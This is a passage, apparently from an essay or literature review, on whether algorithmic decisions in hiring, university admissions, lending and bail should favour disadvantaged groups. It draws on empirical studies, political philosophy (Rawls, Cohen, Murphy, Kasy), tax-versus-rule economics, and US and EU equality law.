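For hiring, the most relevant study is *Hiring as Exploration* by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, first circulated in 2020. A conventional algorithm picks applicants who resemble past successes, so the firm never learns how well the kinds of people it rarely interviewed would do. Li, Raymond and Bergman built an algorithm that gives applicants a bonus when their chance of success is uncertain. Suppose it estimates that a familiar type of applicant succeeds 30% of the time, give or take 2 points, and an unfamiliar type 25%, give or take 10. A conventional algorithm would select the first for interview. Theirs compares the upper ends of the ranges, 32% and 35%, selects the second, and then updates its estimate.

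One study tested an exploring algorithm and a conventional one on applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Compared with the firm's own recruiters, the exploring algorithm more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen for interview, and the people it chose were more likely to end up with a job. The conventional algorithm's choices were also more likely to end up with a job, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

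This is preferential treatment in one sense, since some applicants get an interview despite lower predicted merit. But the bonus depends on how little the firm knows about a type of applicant, and it shrinks as the firm learns. The firm also expects to profit, like the bank that lends at break-even in the hope of a better customer. The result therefore supports preferences only where the under-represented group is also the one the firm knows less about. Li, Raymond and Bergman worked from the company's past records, so they had to estimate how applicants who were never interviewed would have done. They did not measure pay or what happened to the applicants who lost an interview.

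### From scores to people's lives

The cut-offs automatically determine who gets a university place in Brazil, whereas many other algorithms only inform decisions that people make. Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm of this second kind is fair is "effectively a category error", because what happens to people depends on the whole organisation around it.

When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. Lowering Black defendants' scores would not have dealt with this difference in how judges used the scores. The COMPAS simulation did not account for such changes because it assumed that judges would keep responding to scores as before.

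Narayanan's other examples are tools that may not predict anything. When journalists tested one video interview system, it gave the same applicant a much higher score after they added a bookshelf to the background. Auditors could confirm that such a tool treats two groups identically without noticing that it selects almost at random. Lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group would then barely affect the quality of hires, but it would be an odd way to make hiring just, because selection would still be almost random.

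This objection is strong against judging a rule by its statistics, but weaker against premise 3, which is about outcomes. It applies least where the score determines the decision. Narayanan proposes studying decision systems as a whole with the methods of social science, and considering changes that don't alter the algorithm. For instance, a welfare office with a fixed budget may do more good by helping more people than by paying for a better prediction of who needs help most.

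### How an auditor could measure the effect

Kasy and Abebe turn their formula for the effect of a rule change into an audit procedure. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a university, 500 from each group, and a new rule moves 50 places from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one.

0. The auditor makes the normative choices, which here are annual income as the outcome, the between-group gap as the measure and, to begin with, the applicants as the population. Kasy and Abebe recommend reporting every percentile of the distribution as a default.
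1. The auditor works out the welfare weights, which for groups of equal size are +2 for a disadvantaged person and −2 for an advantaged one.
2. The auditor estimates what a place does for people with given features. Say it adds $15,000 a year for the disadvantaged applicants concerned and $10,000 for the advantaged ones, who have better alternatives. In terms of the measure, a place is worth +30,000 for the former and −20,000 for the latter.
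3. The auditor compares each person's chance of admission under the old and new rules. It rises from 0 to 1 for 50 people and falls from 1 to 0 for 50 others.
4. The auditor multiplies the results of steps 2 and 3 and averages them over all applicants. That gives (50 × 30,000 + 50 × 20,000)/1,000, so the gap narrows by $2,500. If the applicants make up 1% of a country in which the groups are also of equal size, the national gap narrows by $25.

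Step 2 is the hard one because, as in the COMPAS simulation, it depends on decisions being as good as random among people with the same recorded features. A firm or university can randomise decisions in an experiment. Otherwise the auditor has to find chance variation in decisions, as Barahona and colleagues did with strict and lenient markers.

The Brazilian evidence also shows that a decision about one person can change other people's outcomes, which the method assumes does not happen. Students who lost places at one university displaced students at others, and the highest-ranked students in Rio earned less even though nobody had taken their places. An auditor who followed the five steps at a single university would miss both effects. Comparing whole areas, as Mello and colleagues did, captures more of these effects but gives less certainty about what caused the difference.

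### Where the evidence supports the premise

There is good evidence that preferential decisions improve disadvantaged groups' access to selective universities and raise the earnings of people whom a preference only just lets in. There is also good evidence that they narrow the gap in average earnings between groups of applicants, mainly from California, where the data cover actual pay. In Brazil, the two large studies disagree about that gap, and both rely on projected or imputed earnings.

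The evidence that preferential decisions reduce inequality is weak for selective high schools and hiring. Chicago's scheme changed who got into its selective high schools, without evident benefit to the students admitted. The best hiring study does not follow applicants past the job offer. The claim is almost untested in lending and bail, where simulations rely on assumptions about borrowers and judges that nobody has checked against a real preferential rule.

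These studies of real admissions did not measure overall inequality, and there is reason to expect any effect on it to be small. In Brazil, 92% of young people from the richest fifth of families finish high school, compared with 56% from the poorest fifth. A university quota cannot directly help someone who left school at 16, so even a university that closed its admissions gap completely would leave many of the worst-off people where they were. This is relevant to whether universities are the right institutions to ask to reduce inequality.

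## Who owes the reduction of inequality, and by what means

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority than to others. Among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, the difference disappears. Members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination and other injustices at school, at work and in housing. The bank predicts repayment accurately and did not cause those injustices, but its lending adds to the wealth gap between the groups.

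Premise 4 of the reconstructed argument is that the decision-maker or its regulator has a duty to reduce the unjust inequality through preferential treatment. Someone can agree that the gap in wealth is unjust and still think schools, landlords or the state should close it. The same paper criticises accounts of algorithmic bias that treat every causal contribution to an unjust situation as wrong. On other accounts of structural injustice, many people can together produce an unjust result even if most or all of them do nothing wrong. If every landlord in a city charges the market rent, for example, some low earners may have nowhere to live, and it is hard to say which landlord wronged them. So the fact that the bank helped widen the gap does not settle whether it must act.

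### The basic structure and its critics

Rawls held that the primary subject of justice is the basic structure of society. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009) cites his definition of this structure as the way the major social institutions assign basic rights and duties and divide the gains from cooperation. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth. Someone who makes one loan or hires one worker cannot foresee how that bargain will combine with millions of others, but the state can correct the combined effect through taxes and public services. People and companies can then pursue their own aims within the rules.

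That leaves individuals with a duty to comply with just institutions and to help set up those that do not yet exist, if doing so does not burden them too much. On this view, the bank must pay its taxes and obey lending law, but it need not consider how its loans affect the distribution of wealth.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the critic of race preference quoted earlier) attacked this division of labour in a 1997 article, *Where the Action Is*, arguing that principles of distributive justice also apply to choices that the law leaves open. For example, an engineer could do the same work for $100,000 after tax but will work hard only for $200,000. If higher taxes would make her work less and leave the poor with less, Rawls's difference principle permits her higher pay. Cohen replied that the inequality is necessary only because she insists on it, and that someone who really accepted the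 principle would not insist.

Cohen also thought that Rawls could not draw the boundary of the basic structure where he needed it. If the basic structure includes only legally enforced institutions, it leaves out the family and social custom, which also shape people's lives from birth. If it includes those, it also includes everyday choices, because a custom is just what people generally do.

Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, rejects the idea that different basic principles apply to institutions and individuals. Institutions matter because they are usually the best means to a just distribution, and in a well-run welfare state a citizen may have to do little more than pay taxes. Where institutions fail, people can consider other means. Suppose a rich woman can spend $10,000 on a hopeless campaign for tax reform or give it to poor families. On Murphy's view she should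 give it to the families, whereas a duty to promote just institutions would require her to fund the campaign.

Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defends Rawls's restriction and denies that it leads to little redistribution or permits unlimited selfishness. A Rawlsian state could tax the engineer heavily, and she would still have ordinary moral duties to other people. But this reply does not help an applicant whose state taxes lightly and whose employer says that reducing inequality is the state's job.

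### An employer, a university and a court

On Rawls's view, the private company that passed over Lakisha and Jamal had no duty to consider how promotions affect the distribution of income. On Cohen's view, the choice to promote purely for profit can be criticised as unjust, although he allowed people to favour their own interests to some extent, because they have their own lives to lead. A company has no such life, so the allowance belongs to its owners and workers. It is stronger for a family that runs a small shop than for the shareholders of a large bank.

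Competition can make it harder for one employer to favour a disadvantaged group on its own. The firm with 30 posts would earn $540,000 if it hired by test score and $420,000 if it hired 15 people from each group, because the second rule yields two fewer capable workers, who bring in $60,000 each. A rival that kept hiring by test score could use the extra $120,000 to cut its prices. If enough customers moved to the rival, the first firm would have fewer posts to offer either group. A law that binds all the firms avoids this problem. This is a practical reason for Rawls's division of labour that Cohen and Murphy could accept.

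Rawls classed universities with firms and churches as associations within the basic structure. A public university fits less well, because it spends tax money, and a state's universities together largely control who can become a doctor or a judge. The education system as a whole belongs to the basic structure, and the duty to make that system just would fall mainly on the legislature, which could lower cut-offs, improve schools or pay for more places. A university that acts alone may also achieve less than it appears to, since students who lose places there can displace others elsewhere, as they did in Brazil.

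Courts are part of the basic structure by any definition, but this does not mean that each judge should try to even out jail time. Rawls's principles apply to the whole system, in which the judge's job is to apply the rules impartially. Murphy could agree, because a society would probably be less just if every judge followed their own theory of distribution. The officials who set the threshold for detention are in a different position because they make the rules.

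Another reason premise 4 is easier to defend for courts is that a court that detains someone imposes a burden, whereas a bank that turns someone down withholds a benefit. Nobody needs a theory of redistribution to think that officials must justify the harm they do. If Zhang is right that each detention does extra damage in neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, the state must take that damage into account because the state is causing it.

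### Justice within one organisation

In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, the sociologist Matthias Kuppler and colleagues (2022) treat an organisation's decisions as problems of local justice. Local justice concerns how relatively independent organisations share out scarce goods such as loans, kidneys or places on training courses. This approach offers a way to assess an organisation's decisions without first settling what the whole of society should look like.

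They treat fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. Their version of fairness requires that errors not depend systematically on who the candidate is. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay might have a just rule, they suggest, because it rewards desert. Its decisions would still be unfair if its algorithm underestimated women's chances of repaying. Another bank might predict everyone's chances equally well but use an unjust rule.

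Kuppler and colleagues consider four principles for the rule: equality, desert, need and efficiency. Suppose a job agency has one place on a course. Ana has a 20% chance of finding work without the course and a 30% chance with it, while Ben's chances are 50% and 75%. Need favours Ana, who is less likely to find work without the course. Efficiency favours Ben, because the course would raise his chances by 25 percentage points and hers by 10. Equality might call for a lottery, and desert might favour whoever has looked harder for work. Even if the agency knew all four percentages exactly, it would still have to choose between these principles.

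This separation supports the earlier conclusion that a university can keep its scores accurate and express a preference through its cut-offs. But it gives little support to premise 4. A rule counts as just if it comes close to a well-justified principle, and a bank could meet that test by rewarding likely repayers or by giving weight to need. Local justice would then permit the preferential rule without requiring it. Like John's, the bank's appeal to desert is weak because a predicted chance of repayment largely describes what similar people have done.

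Kasy and Abebe's criticism of narrow bracketing also applies here. Ten organisations could each follow a defensible local rule and all turn away the same people. None of them would have acted unjustly by this standard, even though those people would have no options left.

### The case for taxes

A preferential rule may also be a wasteful way to make incomes more equal. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that redistribution through legal rules has no advantage over redistribution through taxes and transfers and is typically less efficient. They reason that a rule that takes more from people as they earn more discourages work just as much as a tax does, and also distorts the activity it regulates. This is their answer to the usual defence of such rules, which is that taxes discourage work.

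Suppose high earners pay 30% in income tax, and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1% of their income to the poor, so they give up 31 cents of each extra dollar they earn. If the state replaced the rule with an efficient one and raised the tax to 31%, they would still give up 31 cents and would work the same amount. The poor could receive the same money, and the resources the old rule wasted could be used to make everyone better off.

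In a longer example, accidents under an efficient rule cost each person $1,000 a year on average. If a court instead sets damages by income, the cost falls to $500 for people who earn nothing and rises to $2,000 for people who earn $100,000, increasing linearly in between. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the average cost is $1,250. The court's rule works like an extra income tax of 1.5%, because the cost rises by $1,500 over $100,000 of income. If the state restores the efficient rule, raises its income tax from 20% to 21.5% and adjusts transfers to match, it can leave everyone exactly as well off as under the court's rule and still have the $250 per person that the court's rule wasted.

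Kaplow and Shavell discuss accidents and lawsuits, but their idea carries over to hiring. The table below applies it to the firm with 30 posts. In the last column, the firm hires by test score, and the state taxes away $120,000 of its profit and pays $4,000 to each of the 30 applicants who earn $16,000. The state does not need to know anyone's group, because only rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group earn that little.

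| | Hiring by test score | Hiring 15 from each group | Test score plus transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit after the tax | $540,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Average income, advantaged applicants | $25,000 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| Average income, disadvantaged applicants | $19,500 | $21,250 | $22,500 |
| Between-group gap | $5,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Posts held by disadvantaged applicants | 10 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

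The transfer narrows the gap as much as the preferential rule does and costs the firm the same. It gives the disadvantaged applicants $1,250 more each on average, and no advantaged applicant loses a job. Someone who cares only about income therefore has good reason to prefer it.

The general argument covers the overall distribution of income or wealth, leaves aside what people deserve, and assumes that people notice roughly how much a legal rule takes from them. Kaplow and Shavell allow an exception in principle for rules that affect how much people want to work, for instance by penalising an activity that goes with leisure, but they doubt that this would justify the usual redistributive rules.

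Another limit is that a preference for a group need not discourage work as much as an equivalent tax. The court's rule discourages work because it depends on income. Race does not change when somebody earns more, so a racial preference does not reduce what they keep of each additional dollar. Economists call such a fixed trait a "tag" and have long recognised that redistribution by tag can discourage work less than redistribution by income. The preference still reduces the firm's output, and it can weaken the incentive to train, as in Coate and Loury's model.

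### Goods that money cannot replace

After the transfer, disadvantaged applicants still hold only ten of the thirty posts, as the last row of the table shows. A job brings experience, authority over others and a better chance of the next job, as well as a wage. Some of those benefits would raise later incomes, which a state could also redistribute, but it could not redistribute the experience. Rawls ranked fair opportunity above the difference principle partly because people who are kept out of good positions lose the chance to develop and use their abilities, and money does not restore that chance.

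Taxes are also a poor substitute for correcting inequalities of liberty. A county could pay people for days they should not have spent in jail, but the payment would not return those days or let them vote in an election they missed. In Kaplow and Shavell's framework, an efficient legal rule plus a transfer can leave everyone at least as well off as a redistributive rule because money can make up any difference. Many people would say that no affordable sum makes up for a wrongful month in jail.

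Inequality of standing is harder to address. If all of a city's judges come from one group, transferring money to the other group changes little about who gives orders to whom, and some recipients may find it condescending. A preferential rule would change who becomes a judge, but it might also lead people to question the new judges' ability. Its effect on standing therefore depends on how large the preference is and how the new judges perform.

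The tax argument is therefore strongest for loans, whose value is largely financial, and weakest for detention. University places and jobs fall in between. Favouring disadvantaged applicants for a routine job that people take only for the pay is hard to defend if a transfer is available, but favouring them in law school admissions has a purpose that a transfer could not serve.

### Governments that do not redistribute

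The comparison in the table assumes that the $4,000 is paid. If the legislature refuses to tax the firm, the alternative to preferential hiring is the first column, where the gap is $5,500. Kaplow and Shavell consider whether legal rules should make up for a tax system that redistributes too little. They reply that this raises questions about the role of courts in a democracy, which they do not try to answer. They add that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing. A legislature that opposes redistribution could overturn the rule.

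This reply works well for courts but is weaker for a private employer, which needs no legislative power to change its own hiring rule and may have years before anyone objects. On Murphy's view, the employer should then do whatever most effectively helps the people the state has failed. That could be preferential hiring, training, higher pay for its worst-paid staff or a donation. For example, the firm's $120,000 would buy $3,000 of tuition for each of the 40 disadvantaged applicants. So even if the state's failure passes the duty on to the employer, the employer need not fulfil it by lowering a cut-off.

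It is also unclear how much the employer would owe. In *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, Valentini (2021) argues that Rawls's duty to help bring about just arrangements rarely determines what individuals owe when institutions fail, although many people expect it to. She also argues that the duty becomes less demanding as other people's noncompliance makes a society more unjust. An employer surrounded by uncooperative rivals and a hostile legislature would therefore owe less on this basis than one in a nearly just society, even though its applicants would need more help.

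An employer who says that redistribution is the state's job still has a modest duty not to obstruct it, and cannot consistently pay lobbyists to fight it. The excuse is more convincing if the employer supports redistributive taxes and they are voted down.

### More routes to opportunity

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) want to change the competition for good positions, which preferential treatment and taxes both leave in place. They start from a society imagined by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which warriors receive all the wealth and esteem. A contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and warriors' children usually win because they are better fed and trained. If the judges gave the other children bonus points, some warriors' children would lose their places and object, much as John does.

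Jain and colleagues think this argument about points leaves out a larger fault. Even if every child trained in the same academy from birth, a gifted musician with a weak throwing arm would have no prospects. They follow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a decision that many opportunities depend on a bottleneck. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it strictly rules those opportunities out. They think a severe bottleneck needs attention even if its criteria are accurate and well justified.

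Hiring algorithms can create such bottlenecks because many employers buy the same software. According to Jain and colleagues, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same service to screen résumés. Suppose everyone applies to the same ten firms, which share an algorithm that invites 20% of advantaged applicants and 10% of disadvantaged applicants to interview. Then 80% of advantaged applicants and 90% of disadvantaged applicants get no interview. If each firm used its own algorithm, with the same rates but unrelated errors, only 11% of advantaged applicants and 35% of disadvantaged applicants would get none.

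Both groups do better, and John would have less reason to object to a rejection if nine other firms might judge him differently. Whether the groups become more equal depends on the measure. A disadvantaged applicant's chance of at least one interview rises from half of an advantaged applicant's to almost three quarters of it, but the difference between the two chances grows from 10 to 24 percentage points. Varied algorithms spread the interviews over more people, but they don't increase the number of people hired, because the ten firms have no more jobs than before.

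Jain and colleagues care about giving many kinds of people repeated chances, not about having a variety of decision-makers or criteria for its own sake. They imagine a society with a single algorithm that gives a good life to 99% of people each year and excludes a different 1% each time. Although this society has only one decision-maker and one criterion, it does better than one with ten algorithms that all select the same few applicants.

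This proposal moves the duty away from the individual employer. A firm usually does not know which software its rivals use, and it cannot make the market more varied by itself. A regulator can, and a software company can to some extent, for instance by adding randomness to its selections. The proposal works best where new routes can open without closing others, as with the half-empty private universities in Brazil. If a medical school has 100 places this year, somebody still has to decide whether Carmen or John gets the last one.

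### What a decision rule implies about people's gains

Every answer so far leaves somebody to decide how much one person's gain matters compared with another's. Kasy and Abebe propose a method for comparing existing decisions by how much weight they give to each person's gain. They start from the decision rule and work out which welfare weights would make it the best one, whereas analysts usually choose the weights first and then work out the best rule.

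Suppose a treatment costs 10 per person. It raises the outcome of a type a person by 5 and that of a type b person by 20. Someone who wanted to maximise weighted gains minus costs would treat a person only if

weight × gain > cost.

If the decision-maker treats only people of type a, the weight of type a must be above 10/5 = 2 and the weight of type b below 10/20 = 0.5. The rule therefore makes sense as a welfare policy only if a small gain to a type a person counts more than four times as much as the same gain to a type b person.

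The inference is often less striking. If a university's last place would raise John's income by $20,000 or Carmen's by $15,000, giving it to John implies only that a dollar for Carmen counts for less than 1.33 times as much as a dollar for John. Someone who gives moderately more weight to the poor could agree with that.

Kasy and Abebe suggest that implied weights can serve as one measure of people's effective social power. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018) had already derived such weights from trained classifiers and examined how fairness adjustments change them. But the weights do not reveal motives, since an employer may choose type a people because they are more productive, without considering what a job is worth to them. Calculating the weights also requires knowing the gains of 5 and 20, and estimates of such gains can be as doubtful as those in the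 COMPAS simulation.

The weights also do not establish that the employer owes anyone a different rule. They are more useful to a regulator or a voter, who can compare the weights a rule implies with their own beliefs. Few people would defend a ratio of more than four to one in favour of type a once somebody pointed it out, unless type a people were much worse off.

### Kasy's case for democratic control

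Kasy thinks the choice of weights should be democratic, for two reasons. The first is strategic. If companies mainly maximise profit, their ethical commitments will be cosmetic or will last only as long as they pay. Change then has to come from people who can affect those profits, such as workers who can strike, consumers who can boycott, journalists and legislators. The second is that people should be able to shape the decisions that govern their lives, at work as well as in politics. Kasy therefore wants the people an automated system affects to have a say in its objective and in the control of the data and computing power behind it.

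Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) develops this case. Kasy argues that AI is not too complicated for public debate, because citizens do not need to understand a neural network. They need to know what it maximises, which data it uses and which decisions it controls. Kasy considers democracy in workplaces and schools as well as nations. The mechanisms he discusses include panels of randomly chosen citizens and systems that let people delegate their vote on a subject to someone they trust.

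For the university, such a panel might hear from applicants, teachers and future patients and then set the two cut-offs. This would give the preference a better claim to authority than if a software engineer had chosen it, but the result would depend heavily on who could sit on the panel. Current students might care most about the value of their degree, while residents of a district without doctors might care most about who will work there. In a workplace, current employees would have votes, but rejected applicants might have none. If the workforce came mostly from the advantaged group, democratic control could make a preferential rule less likely.

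### The objection from reasonable disagreement

A vote may also not be enough to justify imposing a contested idea of justice on people who reject it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that when people make laws, write guidelines or campaign, they may demand something of others only if nobody could reasonably disagree that it is required. Calling an algorithm biased in these settings is a demand, because it implies that somebody must fix the algorithm or stop using it. The paper contends that most accounts of bias rest on egalitarian ideas of justice, which people can reasonably reject, and that imposing these ideas would be authoritarian because it would replace other people's judgement with one's own will.

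The paper counts disagreement as reasonable only if both sides are rational and adequately motivated by morality, have equally good evidence, and would still have to disagree if they reasoned flawlessly. A demand to keep the Sabbath fails the test of public justification, but some vaccine mandates pass it because anyone who opposed them would have to make a mistake or lack crucial evidence. Where reasonable disagreement remains, the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories prevails. On this view, an algorithm would count as biased only if its use would wrongly create or deepen an unjust inequality and that charge could itself pass the test.

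If this is right, a regulator could not order the bank to lend at a lower cut-off merely because equality requires it. The objection has less force against a bank that chose the lower cut-off itself, since nobody would be demanding it. The bank's rejected applicants might still ask for a justification.

In the case of the bank, the objection threatens premise 4 more than premise 2. Members of the minority are poorer because of discrimination, and hardly any reasonable view holds that this discrimination was just. Even Nozick thought that past injustices should be rectified. The public dispute is about whether the bank, which did not discriminate, has to rectify them.

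Egalitarians can also question whether a single cut-off should be the default. A public university that uses one imposes it on Carmen, who can reasonably disagree that predicted grades should decide who becomes a doctor. If every rule for sharing out places is open to reasonable disagreement, the university has to impose a rule with which some people can reasonably disagree. Preferring the least demanding theory doesn't settle the matter, because a single cut-off demands less of John but more of Carmen. The default is easier to defend for a private bank, because the regulator can leave the bank alone.

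Some philosophers who reject the requirement of public justification seem as rational and well informed as its defenders. If reasonable people can reject the requirement, then by its own standard it cannot be imposed on regulators. Defenders could answer that the critics are mistaken, but egalitarians can say the same about libertarians, and nobody has access to flawless reasoners who could settle either dispute.

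### When a majority refuses

California's voters banned racial preferences at public universities, while Brazil's legislature adopted reserved places. If democratic decisions determined what justice requires, similar preferences could be unjust in California and required in Brazil. People who say that justice requires preferential treatment normally mean that it does so however people vote, so they must accept that a majority can decide unjustly.

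A majority that votes against favouring a disadvantaged group may have the authority to decide, even if it is wrong. Similarly, a citizen who thinks a tax is unfairly low can still believe that the tax office should collect only what the law prescribes. Rawls left room for this view in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought a constitution should protect basic liberties, but he left fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle to ordinary politics, because citizens can be expected to disagree about them. If voters rejected separate admissions cut-offs, a public university would generally have to keep a single one. Supporters of separate cut-offs could argue for another vote, and the university could meanwhile spend more on tutoring and recruitment.

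A majority has less authority when it decides on its own advantages. Even under a fair procedure, a disadvantaged minority can lose every vote on an inequality because the people who benefit from it outnumber them. This matters most for detention. If voters insisted on a threshold that jailed harmless people from one group far more often than those from other groups, the people jailed would lose their liberty, which Rawls would not leave to an ordinary majority.

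Kasy proposes democratic control of algorithms' objectives and expects it to bring them closer to social welfare. But supporters of preferential treatment for university places and jobs would have to accept that voters might choose to give every dollar the same weight, whoever receives it. Kasy calls a sum weighted this way "very anti-egalitarian". An egalitarian could then say that the voters had failed in a duty of justice, and that they, before any bank or employer, owed the disadvantaged group something better.

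## How equality law classes preferential treatment

Constitutions, treaties and statutes already define discrimination, so voters and university officials rarely decide from scratch whether Carmen may have a lower cut-off than John. American law treats a racial preference as discrimination unless it meets a very demanding test. European Union law allows preferences within limits. A United Nations convention and the highest courts of South Africa and India treat some preferences as part of equality itself.

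### The American rule after 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public bodies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard to private universities that take federal money. Under that standard, a university must show that it has a compelling interest and that using race is necessary to serve it. Chief Justice Roberts found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. He also found that their racial categories were crude and that their programmes had no end point. He reasoned that because places are limited, favouring some applicants by race necessarily disadvantages others, which is John's complaint.

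The Court did accept one remedial interest, which is repairing specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Repairing the general effects of discrimination across society does not qualify. American constitutional law therefore leaves some room for corrective justice but almost none for the argument that a gap between racial groups is itself a reason for a preference.

A university may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected her life, if it treats this as evidence of her own character or abilities. Carmen could get credit for persisting at a school that discriminated against her, but an algorithm could not add ten points to her score because of her race. A lower cut-off for poor applicants of every race does not raise the same problem. Roberts warned universities not to do indirectly what they may not do directly, so using a criterion purely as a stand-in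 for race is risky. In 2024, however, the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for top students from each middle school, partly to increase diversity.

The ruling does not directly settle what private employers may do, because Title VII, a different part of the Civil Rights Act, governs hiring. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county had promoted Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who scored 75. Women held none of the 238 positions in the same job category. The Court upheld the promotion because sex was one factor among several in a flexible, temporary plan. The Court has not overruled that decision, but many lawyers doubt it would reach the same result today.

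For a hiring algorithm, a rule that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 may matter more. It forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race or sex. Under this rule, it makes no difference whether an employer alters Carmen's score or lowers her cut-off, although the choice matters for the accuracy of scores. It is less clear whether a machine-learned ranking of applicants counts as such a test.

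An employer has more freedom before it uses a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that the city could not do this without strong evidence that the exam was illegal, but added that employers may consider fairness to every racial group when they design a test. By analogy, the company in Kasy's example could probably drop predicted evening availability from its model before promoting anyone, but reranking Lakisha and Jamal by race afterwards would be much harder to defend.

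The Harvard ruling also does not directly cover private lenders, but an 1866 statute forbids racial discrimination in private contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that statute to block a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however, expressly allows creditors to set up "special purpose credit programs" for an economically disadvantaged class of people or to meet special social needs, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

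### Disparate impact since 2025

The law can ban preferences and still impose a duty to avoid needlessly harming a group. In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it takes no account of race or sex but excludes one group more often without adequate justification. The firm with 30 posts hired half of its advantaged applicants and a quarter of its disadvantaged ones. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring rate below four fifths of the other group's was evidence of disparate impact, and this firm's ratio is one half. The firm could respond that its test predicts who will do the job well. The disadvantaged applicants could then try to show that another test would serve the firm equally well and exclude fewer of them.

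This doctrine gives employers a reason to look for better tests, but it does not require them to hire people with lower predicted merit. Title VII expressly does not require preferences merely to correct a workforce imbalance. A firm would normally win its case if its prediction is accurate and a less exclusionary one could not match it.

The federal government has nevertheless been dismantling its enforcement of disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, told its staff to close cases that rested on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Job applicants can still sue under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into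 that statute in 1991 and these measures did not change it. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and only Congress or the Court can reverse that.

Lending rules have changed most. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and adds prohibitions and conditions for special purpose credit programs. Cooley reports that the bureau largely kept its November 2025 proposal, which barred for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a program. NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the rule, concludes that it practically ends these programs at for-profit lenders. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access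 Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on how to set up the programs, calling it "now outdated".

A bank that rejects minority applicants because of accurate predictions is therefore under less federal pressure to look for another model, and it has less freedom to favour those applicants. Courts may still disagree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such challenge.

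### European limits on positive action

European Union law calls preferential treatment "positive action". The EU treaties and equality directives allow member states to adopt it for the under-represented sex at work, and the directives also allow it for race and other characteristics. The EU's Court of Justice has set its limits mainly in cases about women in public employment.

In *Kalanke* (1995), two people applied to manage a section of Bremen's parks department. The city considered them equally qualified, and its law gave the post to the woman because women held fewer than half of the jobs at that level. The court ruled against Bremen because the law gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In the court's view, such a rule replaced equal opportunity with a result that equal opportunity was supposed to produce.

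Two years later, in *Marschall*, a male teacher challenged a similar rule in North Rhine-Westphalia. The rule gave equally qualified women priority for promotion unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The court accepted it, provided that every man received an objective assessment of all the criteria specific to him and those criteria did not discriminate against women. The court also recognised that prejudice about women's careers can disadvantage them even when they are equally qualified.

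Both rules only broke ties between equally qualified candidates, so neither was preferential treatment in the sense of holding women to a lower standard. A Swedish rule on professorships went further. It required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the difference was very large. The court rejected this rule in *Abrahamsson* (2000).

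Suppose a hiring algorithm adds five points to every woman's score. If a man and a woman both score 80, she always wins and nobody considers his circumstances, which resembles Bremen's rule. If he scores 82 and she scores 80, she wins by 85 to 82, which resembles the Swedish rule. An automatic bonus would therefore probably be unlawful for public jobs in both situations. A lawful system could identify near-equal candidates and pass them to an official with real power to choose the man. Much would depend on what counts as equal, because if the score has a margin of error of three points, an employer could argue that candidates scoring 80 and 82 are equally qualified.

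The court allows stronger preferences at stages before the final selection. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted rules in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of certain training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women. A 2022 EU directive on company boards makes some preference compulsory. Listed companies that miss a target for the under-represented sex must favour candidates of that sex, but only when choosing between equally qualified candidates, and with exceptions for individual cases.

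### Preference as part of equality

A court may also hold that a preference does not depart from equality. The university then has less to justify, and John must show that the measure falls outside the idea of equality or harms him too much.

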